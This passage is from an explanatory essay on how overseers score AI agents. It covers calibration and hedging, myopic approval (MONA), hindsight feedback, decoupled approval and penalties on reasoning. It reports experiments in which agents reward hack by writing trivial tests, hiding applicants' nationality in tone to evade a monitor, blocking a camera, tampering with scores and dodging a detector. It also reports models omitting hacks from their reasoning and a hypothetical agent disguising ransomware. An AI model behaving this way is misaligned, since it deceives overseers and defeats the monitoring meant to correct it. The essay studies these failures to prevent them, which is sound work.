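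The reply shows that a human can approve of using knowledge they don't have. It doesn't recover the winnings when the human wrongly distrusts the agent, but Demski accepted that loss because people shouldn't want an agent to act on beliefs they have good reason to doubt. Shah also worried about agents that win approval by explaining themselves. An explanation changes the human's beliefs, so the agent could manipulate the standard it was trying to meet. Demski endorsed the proposal only as far as they accepted updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. They did not entirely accept that theory.

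## Hedging, caution and admitted uncertainty

An overseer can teach an agent to be reckless if the overseer knows more than the agent does. In Christiano's bridge example, Arthur, the agent, thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh, the overseer, knows whether it will hold. If crossing safely is worth 10, a detour 8 and a collapse −1,000, Arthur's choice depends on how Hugh turns these values into ratings.

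| How Hugh rates | Crossing, on average | Detour, on average | Arthur's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is in fact best, 0 for the other | 0.99 | 0.01 | Cross |
| 5 stars for a safe crossing, 4 for the detour, 1 for a collapse | 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96 | 4 | Cross |
| The value of what happens | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1 | 8 | Detour |
| 1 for the action that is best given what Arthur knows, 0 for the other | 0 | 1 | Detour |

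Under the first rule, Arthur crosses whenever he thinks the bridge is more likely to hold than to collapse. Given the true values, he should cross only if the chance of collapse is below 2/1,010, or about 0.2%. The rule is therefore wrong for every risk between 0.2% and 50%.

The last two rows are the remedies from Christiano's proposal on Arbital. If Hugh rates actions by what Arthur could know, he rates the detour highly even on days when the bridge is sound. He then has to know what evidence Arthur had, which is easier if he can follow Arthur's reasoning. If Hugh instead rates by the size of gains and losses, he can use everything he knows, because Arthur averages them using his own probabilities.

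The second remedy needs a scale that can show how much worse a disaster is than a detour. Five stars are too few, because they make the gap between a detour and a safe crossing a third as large as the gap between a collapse and a detour, which is far too large. On a scale from 0 to 1 that kept the true proportions, the detour and the safe crossing would differ by only 0.002, too little for any human rater to distinguish. A designer can avoid this problem by fixing the penalty for each kind of disaster in advance and asking overseers to rate only the ordinary differences.

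An agent that learns from ratings of outcomes can also miss rare disasters. If each crossing has a 1% chance of collapsing the bridge, the bridge has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of surviving 50 crossings. Every crossing will then have earned more than the detour, even with perfectly proportioned ratings. An overseer who rates the risk of each crossing can give it a low rating before any collapse.

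### Guessing and "I don't know"

A language model that admits it doesn't know an answer gives up a possible point on that question for a benefit that only shows across many answers. Most tests of language models give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores below "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

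Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a passable answer with invented facts. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. The researchers argue that this explains why models keep inventing facts despite later training meant to stop them. They don't test this argument about incentives by training models under different grading rules.

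They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability c, answering has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% confident then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence it expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

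The threshold, t, has the same role as the severity of a collapse. For brainstorming, t can be 0, which restores right-or-wrong grading. For a drug dose, it might be 0.9, with a penalty of 9 for a mistake. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in the instructions, because no single model can do best at every threshold without being told which one applies, unless it is always right.

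### Do raters mark down admitted uncertainty?

Chatbots also learn from people's preferences between replies, which may add a further bias against hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with strengtheners such as "I'm certain" 0.82, and statements with weakeners such as "I think" −1.86. Models trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners, while models trained without it did the opposite.

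The same researchers counted these expressions in replies that human annotators had chosen or rejected. They had expected annotators to favour strengtheners, but found only a bias against weakeners. This is weaker evidence than the reward model's scores, because a reply that contains "I think" may also be worse in other ways. An experiment that changed only the wording would test whether annotators object to the hedge itself.

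*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested preferred replies that stated high confidence, though to varying degrees. These studies used models that are now old, but the mechanism they identify can operate wherever a rater judges one reply without knowing whether it is true, because the rater can see the confident wording but not the error.

Current models still differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and tells them to abstain unless they are confident. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the company's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were wrong, partly right or abstentions.

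In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort. The figures show that a model can be both knowledgeable and willing to abstain, but not which part of training caused the differences.

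The choice of penalty can reverse the ranking of these models. Artificial Analysis subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. On this measure, Carbon scored 54, Opus 48 and Argon 46. Opus's score and guessing rate imply that it answered about 65% of questions correctly and 17% wrongly. The last column below applies a penalty of 9 to the same answers.

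| Model | Right | Wrong | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 65 | 48 | about −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 58 | 54 | about 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 48 | 46 | about 29 |

Each model ranks first in one column. The last column disadvantages Opus, which might have abstained more often if its instructions had included a penalty of 9.

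### Calibration needs many answers

If an assistant says it is 90% sure and is wrong, the overseer can't conclude that it was overconfident, since answers given with well-judged 90% confidence are wrong about one time in ten. An assistant is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise for every other level of confidence. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain about 30% of the times that a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is therefore a property of the policy, like the guard's probability of checking each door.

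A small sample is weak evidence of whether an assistant is well calibrated. Suppose two assistants each claim 90% confidence in their answers, but one is right 90% of the time and the other only 70%. The chance of seven or fewer right answers out of ten is 7% for the first and 62% for the second, so an overseer who sees seven can't be sure which assistant gave them. With 100 answers, the chance of 80 or fewer right is about 0.2% for the first and 99% for the second.

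Scores for single answers can still train calibration if the grader knows the truth. One standard method, the Brier score, penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An assistant whose real chance of being right is 70% can expect these penalties:

| Stated confidence | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 |
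| 90% | 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 |

The assistant gets the lowest average penalty by stating its confidence honestly, although claiming 100% would have scored better on each question it gets right. An annotator who judges replies by their tone can't score them this way.

Kalai and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require the model to state probabilities. The designer asks the same questions at different confidence thresholds and compares how often the model answers and how often it is right. At a threshold of 0.9, at least 90% of the answers it gives should be right. The designer also doesn't have to decide how much confidence a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" expresses.

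Evidence on how RLHF affects calibration depends on what researchers measure. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites work in which RLHF made the probabilities a model assigned to its words less calibrated, but made the confidence it stated as a number more calibrated. The paper still concludes that RLHF makes models' wording more overconfident. Asking a model for a number may therefore be safer than relying on its wording.

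### Hedges spread over several decisions

A hedge often protects against a loss from another action, so an overseer who sees the two separately may reject both. Suppose a purchasing agent can order ice cream, umbrellas or both for a small shop. A hot summer and a cool one are equally likely, and the shop can't survive a loss of more than 15.

| Order | Hot summer | Cool summer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
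| Ice cream | 30 | −20 | 5 |
| Umbrellas | −12 | 10 | −1 |
| Both | 18 | −10 | 4 |

An overseer who judges each order alone refuses the ice cream because it could ruin the shop, and refuses the umbrellas because they lose money on average. The shop earns nothing, though placing both orders would have earned an average of 4 without risking ruin. The overseer needs to see the orders together, and better forecasts of the weather's probabilities would not help.

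People make a similar mistake even when nothing connects the risks and both decisions are in front of them. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave people two choices to make at the same time:

- Choose between (A) a sure gain of 240 and (B) a 25% chance of gaining 1,000.
- Choose between (C) a sure loss of 750 and (D) a 75% chance of losing 1,000.

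Many people prefer the sure gain (A) in the first choice and the gamble (D) in the second. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining 240 and a 75% chance of losing 760. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining 250 and a 75% chance of losing 750, which is better by 10 in either outcome. Yet 73% of participants chose A and D when the stakes were large and hypothetical, and 60% did so for small amounts of real money.

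Economists call this narrow bracketing, which means making each decision without regard to the others. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) repeated the experiment and added a version that listed the four possible combinations with their total gains and losses.

| Participants and stakes | Chose A and D in two separate choices | Chose A and D from the combined list |
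|---|---|---|
| London laboratory, small real stakes | 28% of 53 | 0% of 45 |
| US survey, large hypothetical stakes | 66% of 88 | 6% of 86 |

Participants in the separate version had read both decisions before making either, and knew that the results would be added together. Having the information was therefore not enough, and most of the improvement came from somebody doing the addition for them. This helped less in another pair of choices, where the share who chose the worse combination fell only from 50% to 29%. Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain this.

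They also prove that the mistake does not depend on Tversky and Kahneman's particular numbers. Someone who brackets narrowly can end up with a worse combination whenever the amount they would pay to avoid a gamble changes as the same sum is added to all its outcomes. This condition holds for nearly every pattern of risk-taking that economists consider realistic. An overseer who scores each option by its average value avoids the mistake, because B averages 250 to A's 240, while C and D both average −750.

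Average values would not help the shop, however, because its limit on losses applies to the total. In such cases, the agent can submit the orders as one proposal, or the overseer can score each new order by how it changes the combined result. After the ice cream order, adding umbrellas reduces the largest possible loss from 20 to 10, at an average cost of 1.

### Frequent reviews

Reviewing results too often can make an overseer too cautious. Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested this in 1997 with a bet that participants could make nine times. Each unit they bet had a one-third chance of winning 2.5 units and a two-thirds chance of being lost, for an average gain of 1/6 of a unit. One group decided on each bet separately and saw the result before the next. The other group fixed its bets for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. The first group bet about half of its money on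 average, and the second bet about two thirds.

The usual explanation is that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and see more losses when they check more often. Suppose a bet wins 2.5 units a third of the time and otherwise loses one unit. Three such bets together lose only if all three fail, which happens about 30% of the time. If an overseer counts losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains, a single bet scores 2.5/3 − 1.5 × 2/3 = −0.17, while three bets judged together score about +0.06. The overseer would therefore refuse each bet individually but approve all three as a group.

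Researchers disagree about how widely myopic loss aversion applies. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *A Stress Test of Myopic Loss Aversion*, note that many studies have confirmed the effect, but that recent evidence suggests it is limited to highly artificial settings. The participants in these experiments were also not scoring artificial agents. Still, an overseer who reviews every command sees more setbacks than one who reviews a day's work, so designers should check whether the same overseers give different scores when they review longer stretches.

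### Good decisions with bad results

Overseers who see the result of a decision may also judge the result instead of the decision. In five studies by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, published in 1988, students read about choices other people had made under uncertainty. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the physician's thinking as better when they read that the operation had succeeded than when they read that the patient had died. They knew everything relevant that the physician had known, and those who were asked said the outcome should not affect their ratings.

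This outcome bias is especially bad for hedges. The bridge holds on 99 days out of 100, so an overseer who looks back usually sees a detour as wasted and a crossing as a success. The simplest protection is to collect the rating before the result is known, or to hide the result from the rater. Training on real or simulated outcomes lacks this protection but has other advantages.

Results are informative when the overseer can't see how carefully somebody acted. Suppose half of all surgeons are careful and lose 8% of their patients, while the other half are careless and lose 24%. After a death, the probability that the surgeon was careless rises from 50% to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.08) = 75%. Baron and Hershey's students didn't need to make this kind of inference, because the description already told them what the physician knew. An overseer who can read an agent's evidence and reasoning is in nearly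 the same position, and should give the outcome little weight.

### When a hedge deserves a low score

Some hedges protect only the agent. If a user asks whether a bridge will hold and the assistant replies that "there are some risks", no outcome could prove the reply wrong. An estimate that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing can be checked against many similar bridges, and it tells the user enough to choose the detour. A cautious answer can still be informative. Kalai and colleagues contrast an exact but invented birthday with "sometime in autumn", which is less precise but still rules out most of the year.

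An overseer reading one reply can ask what evidence would count against it, while a designer looking at many replies can check whether the model hedges more often when it is wrong. If a warning appears equally often with right and wrong answers, it doesn't help users decide which answers to trust, and raters are justified in marking it down.

A model can also avoid mistakes by refusing too many questions. Under Artificial Analysis' scoring, a model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. They acknowledge this as a limitation, though every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. A low guessing rate alone is also poor evidence of good judgement. In an undated snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a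 small model without step-by-step reasoning. Guessing rates are therefore more informative when compared alongside the share of right answers.

The penalty rule can take the cost of refusing into account. If a wrong answer costs w and an unnecessary search for the answer elsewhere costs the user k, "I don't know" should score −k instead of 0. Answering is then better when

c > (w − k)/(1 + w).

With w = 3 and no penalty for refusing, the model should answer when its confidence is above 75%. If refusing carries a penalty of 1, the threshold drops to 50%. Low scores would then be justified for a model that kept refusing at 70% confidence.

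The same calculation applies to protective actions. If the chance of a collapse is 0.1% instead of 1%, crossing is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, so the detour, worth 8, is the worse choice. An agent that proposes a hedge should therefore state the loss it guards against, how likely that loss is and how much value the protection gives up. The overseer can dispute any of these numbers, but should not mark the agent down because the bridge did not collapse.

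## Short horizons, visible outcomes and reward hacking

Designers could avoid many of these losses by training agents on the outcomes of whole runs. A diagnostic test or a clarifying question would then earn credit whenever it led to success, even if an overseer hadn't seen the point beforehand. But agents trained this way also find harmful strategies that the overseer can't understand, and a designer may prefer to lose some good actions rather than risk those strategies.

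### Strategies the overseer cannot follow

AlphaGo's move 37, which top players took for a blunder, is the best example of what training on outcomes can achieve. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, and the rules of Go define a win exactly, so nobody had to understand the move to find out whether it worked.

Few jobs have a highly reliable reward. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that if a software agent earns a high score in a way its overseer can't follow, it may have found a good strategy that people never discovered, or it may have reached an unfamiliar situation in which the reward is wrong. The overseer can't always tell which, and may not even notice anything unusual.

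Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. A single undesired action can be enough, as when a chatbot flatters a user to get a better rating. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy whose high return depends on at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient alone. Farquhar and colleagues expect such strategies to be harder to detect, because there are far more sequences of actions than single actions and because early steps can undermine the checks on later ones.

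### How MONA removes the incentive

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains the agent with a horizon of one step and relies on the overseer to consider later consequences. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead credits each action with the rewards that actually follow it.

Suppose an agent can start a job honestly or by disabling a check. The overseer correctly expects the honest start to be worth 4, and sees no use in disabling the check. But once the check is off, the agent can earn 10 at the next step by faking the result.

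| First step | Score with MONA | Score with ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Start honestly | 4 | 4 |
| Disable the check | 0 | 10 |

An agent in training with MONA may still disable the check by chance and then collect the reward of 10. That reward makes it more likely to fake results when a check is already off, but no more likely to disable one. This works even if the overseer doesn't detect the fraud, as long as disabling the check doesn't look useful to them.

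Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. An agent has a control incentive over some quantity if changing it directly would raise the score that training maximizes. This is possible only if the action affects the quantity and the quantity affects a reward that counts towards the action's score. Every later state and reward meets both conditions under ordinary reinforcement learning, but under MONA only the action's immediate result, its own reward and its approval do.

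Because approval is on that list, the agent still gains by making a bad action look promising. Letting agents explain their actions before the overseer scores them can make such deception more likely. The proof also covers only what training rewards. A model might pursue a long-term hack for another reason, such as a character its developers instilled in it, and a short horizon would not prevent that.

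### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same scores for every step and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The code's score depended mainly on the share of these tests it passed. For one problem, checking whether a triangle is isosceles, an agent could write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, then write code that always answers "true".

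Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned this kind of trick. They reached high measured scores, but their code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Agents trained with MONA had lower measured scores but wrote better code. Agents tried the trick during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced the simple tests that made it possible. The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and this may have affected what it tried.

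The loan task also had two steps. The agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

Agents with ordinary training scored higher than they could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. They had learned to convey nationality through tone. In two applications that were identical except for nationality, the agent's rewrites described a Welsh woman's finances favourably but warned that an English woman had very little disposable income. The data favoured the Welsh applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, these agents' scores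 fell sharply. MONA agents scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change hardly affected their scores.

In the camera gridworld, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, the run continues and the agent can push in a second box. Each box adds 1 to the reward, and every other move subtracts 0.01. Runs last at most 50 moves, according to Heath, so the penalty for the extra moves is always smaller than the reward for the second box. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, and MONA agents did not.

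Farquhar and colleagues built all three settings so that hacking would increase the reward. The results therefore show that a short horizon can prevent multi-step hacks, but not how often such hacks arise in ordinary training. Both settings with language models lasted only two steps, so they don't show how well the method works on long tasks.

### Longer horizons and weaker foresight

The researchers used the gridworld to test horizons between these extremes. At a horizon of h, training counts the real rewards of the next h steps and relies on the overseer's approval for everything after that. They also added random errors to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight.

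With accurate approval, the agent did the job properly at a horizon of one and started blocking the camera at longer ones. With less accurate approval, short-horizon agents failed the job more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to do well. Even when the approval errors were large, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. Researchers can easily find that horizon in a gridworld, where they can count the hacks, but it is harder to find in a real job because the hacks that matter most are the ones nobody has noticed.

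Heath tested approval from a learned model in the same gridworld. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the approval score was the difference between the two probabilities.

| Training | Hacked | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
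| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything also fails to hack. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the agents in the first two rows, and ran most configurations only once. More training might have produced a competent agent or a hacking one. The result does show that a short horizon is not enough to get a useful agent, and someone still has to build an overseer with enough foresight.

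### The dispute over short-sighted training

Researchers disagreed about short-sighted training well before MONA. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who questioned its value in 2020. Its defenders include Rohin Shah, their paper's senior author.

The sceptical case starts from an equivalence. For any approval scores M(s, a), there is a reward that would lead a far-sighted agent to the same choices:

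R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · (highest M available in s′).

In the refactoring example, without discounting, a skilful overseer scores shipping at 5 and refactoring at 9, and afterwards scores the skilful continuation at 10. The equivalent reward for refactoring is 9 − 10 = −1, which is its real reward. An overseer who expects clumsy work scores refactoring at 2, so the equivalent reward is 2 − 10 = −8. A far-sighted agent then gets −8 + 10 = 2 from refactoring and 5 from shipping, so it ships, as the short-sighted agent does.

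A suitable reward could therefore produce any behaviour that approval can, including the mistakes. Training an agent on short horizons also does not necessarily stop it from thinking about the long term, as defenders of short horizons accept. If the overseer approves of actions that serve a long-term plan, the agent has to think ahead to predict which actions those are.

Sceptics also object to the burden on the overseer. A simple program can determine who won a game of Go, but scoring AlphaGo's moves as they happened would have required a better player than AlphaGo. An overseer who gives rewards can judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after somebody has tried it, but one who gives approval in advance has to understand every method the agent is supposed to learn.

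An overseer who can predict the long-term effects of each action might lose the protection that step-by-step approval was meant to provide. Imagine an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill the later chapters with persuasive propaganda. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. A detailed prediction would contain the propaganda, which might then persuade the overseer to approve. An overseer who can't predict in such detail is safe from this, but also can't see why an agent designing a rocket needs a particular bolt months before assembly, so on this view their approval is too weak to train a capable agent.

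The defence of step-by-step approval rests on which mistakes people actually make. An agent that maximises a simple reward over a long run usually benefits from acquiring resources and avoiding interruption, because both help to increase almost any total. A slightly wrong reward can therefore lead to a catastrophe. With approval, the overseer would have to like each step towards it, so a slightly wrong score usually leads only to a slightly worse action. Approval errors still add up over a run, but a short-sighted agent doesn't steer towards the situations where they are largest.

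The equivalence doesn't refute this argument, because no designer would think of giving refactoring a reward of −8. They could calculate that number only if they already had the approval scores. Converting the scores into rewards would also make the agent repeat the overseer's work of figuring out which actions led to success.

With or without step-by-step approval, somebody has to predict an action's long-term effects, because nobody can wait decades to score it. Defenders of approval want the overseer to make the prediction because nobody can yet trust the agent's idea of a good outcome. The overseer could be a team of people with AI assistance, more capable than the agent but too slow to do the job itself. An agent overseen by such a team could still be more capable than any unaided person.

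Sceptics reply that an overseer who notices a dangerous step can just as well give it a low reward. And if the overseer approves of whatever seems likely to increase some quantity, the agent learns to acquire resources, as it would from a reward. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how people judge actions. Approval will contain much the same errors as a reward if people can only predict consequences and rate those, but it will include information that a simple reward leaves out if they also reject some kinds of action outright, such as deceiving a customer.

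In Knox and Stone's experiment with the water-seeking robot, too much praise did no harm at a horizon of one but usually ruined training when agents added up the praise over future steps. This supports the defenders' view of small errors. But every trainer could see the way to the water, so the experiment doesn't show what happens on tasks the overseer doesn't understand, where the sceptics' case is strongest.

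### Letting the overseer see the outcome

A compromise is to keep the short horizon but have the overseer judge an action only after seeing what it led to, which takes less foresight. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this hindsight feedback also makes agents more honest, because an agent can't persuade the overseer that a bad result was good.

The study tested chatbots that advise users on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot knows the features of three products, and the user has to ask about them. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product that lacks what the user needs has a utility of −1. Buying a suitable product has a utility equal to the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the user paid, so paying 500 when 400 would have been enough gives 0.8.

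Suppose the user wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. An honest chatbot says so, and the disappointed user buys nothing. A dishonest one claims that a television has 8K, and the user leaves happy despite a utility of −1. If the user rates the conversation immediately, honesty is a short-term sacrifice, and training will discourage it for the same reason it discourages clarifying questions.

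Liang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. A 70-billion-parameter model simulated the user and the outcomes, and judged the service. When it rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training but utility fell below zero, so users would have been better off buying nothing. When it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the required feature, satisfaction and utility both rose, and utility ended above zero. In a separate online study, people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot also made better choices and were more satisfied.

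Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the chatbot's incentive to exaggerate, provided that the simulator doesn't read the conversation. The chatbot can then influence what the user believes about a television, but not how the simulator represents it. The simulator's errors can still train the chatbot to give bad advice, but the chatbot can't gain by making those errors worse.

Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight feedback stops models from telling users what they want to hear, which is a single-step hack, but risks bringing back multi-step hacks. They tested this in the loan task by changing how the overseer approved the rewritten application. A frozen copy of the model made a decision based on the rewrite, and the result became the approval score. The agent still trained at a horizon of one, but it again learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its text. The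 frozen copy used the tone to make decisions that earned more reward.

The two experiments are compatible because one outcome measure was more trustworthy than the other. In the shopping task, higher utility meant a better purchase, but in the loan task, the outcome measure rewarded discrimination that the designers wanted to prevent. Hindsight is therefore a good remedy when the overseer can measure what matters and the agent's words are the main source of error, but a poor one when the agent can exploit the measure. Human overseers would also have to avoid judging sound decisions by unlucky results.

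Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of constructing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest methods use only predictions, either the overseer's own or outside forecasters'. The table lists three other methods, which use outcomes, from least to most risky.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval score | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Finishes the job, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
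| Lets the agent finish the job in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the job for real | The agent has the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

They have not tested the whole ranking, but two remedies from earlier sections belong near the bottom of it. CollabLLM scored replies by simulating the rest of the conversation, and programs label reasoning steps by having a model finish the solution many times. Both methods protect actions with delayed benefits, but they also create a risk of reward hacking. The risk is small when the final check is as reliable as checking the answer to an arithmetic problem. It is larger when the final check is a judge model's opinion, because the agent can learn early moves that make the later conversation look better than it is.

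### Tampering with the score

A short horizon also doesn't stop the agent from interfering with the score for its current action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the overseer to score the other, and training uses only that score.

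Suppose the overseer would honestly score the intended action at 5 and tampering at 1, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next.

| Situation | Score for the intended action | Score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer scores the action taken | 5 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Decoupled, and the agent has not tampered | 5 | 1 |
| Decoupled, and the agent has tampered | 5 + 10 = 15 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

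With decoupling, the intended action leads by 4 whatever the agent has just done, so tampering never looks better.

The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The simulation stored each score as the distance between two movable blocks, so an agent could change its score by pushing a block.

| Training | Runs with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
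| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training with scores the agent can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

Short-sighted approval produced most of the improvement, even without decoupling. Agents trained with it pushed a block when they met one on the way to an apple, but did not look for blocks. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of the agent in the last row, which had no reason to tamper and presumably moved blocks by accident. With a different learning algorithm, tampering fell from 26% to 12%.

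Penalizing tampering worked much worse. The researchers trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent that had never encountered the detector. When they added its output as a penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning, the new agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of runs and escaped detection in 46%.

Decoupled approval also has weaknesses. Its guarantee assumes that tampering changes the scores of all actions equally. That assumption fails if an agent persuades the overseer that one particular action is good. Overseers also have to judge actions the agent never takes, without seeing the results. In the experiment, a network that had learned from the true rewards supplied the approval, so the overseer was excellent at predicting how good an action would be.

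### Penalties on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read it to check for shortcuts. Penalizing the reasoning can make this check less useful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google, when a penalty for taking shortcuts in one training run also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

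Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1).

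In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the other run, though it comes from a single pair of runs. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

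A short horizon would probably not have helped, because a model's reasoning and its answer usually count as one step. Within that step, the model could keep the reward for the shortcut and avoid the penalty by leaving out a few words. MONA prevented hidden messages in the loan task only because the rewrite and the decision were separate steps.

Process reward models score reasoning step by step, usually by rating whether each step is correct. That is different from penalizing talk of shortcuts, so Google's figures don't measure the effect of these reward models. But a model that loses points for writing down a doubtful idea could learn to omit it and still act on it. The overseer would then see tidier reasoning and know less about how the model reached its answer.

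### When a short horizon is worth its cost

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They judged that those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They advised improving monitoring first. This advice depends on both conditions, so developers need to recheck them for each new generation of models.

They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable and the monitor may miss some. In their example, an agent tasked with making money starts sending emails that contain ransomware, and a scanner for malicious code catches it. If developers then penalise the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner flags its emails, it may learn to compress the code so the scanner no longer recognises it. Under MONA the agent has no reason to learn this, because compressing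 the code doesn't look useful to an overseer, even one who has never thought of the trick. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

The designer also has to decide what counts as one step. A step should be small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it and the overseer can judge it accurately, but making it any smaller removes useful freedom. For example, if a software agent's step is a single command, the overseer has to foresee the value of each diagnostic test. If the step is instead "find out why the data job fails and report back", the agent can run the tests it wants on a copy of the data, and the overseer scores the report.

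Different parts of the same job can have different horizons. An agent can safely train on outcomes while it searches for a faster sorting program, provided that exact checks it can't alter confirm that the program is faster and sorts correctly. When the agent decides whom to email or which files to delete, the only check may be a person's impression of the result, so a short horizon is easier to justify.

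## Rating plans, whole runs or rules instead of single actions

An overseer can approve more than single commands and final outcomes. The agent that repairs the broken data job could submit a command with the reason for it, a plan for the repair, or the finished repair. The overseer could also review a batch of repairs, or approve a written rule for how the agent should handle every repair.

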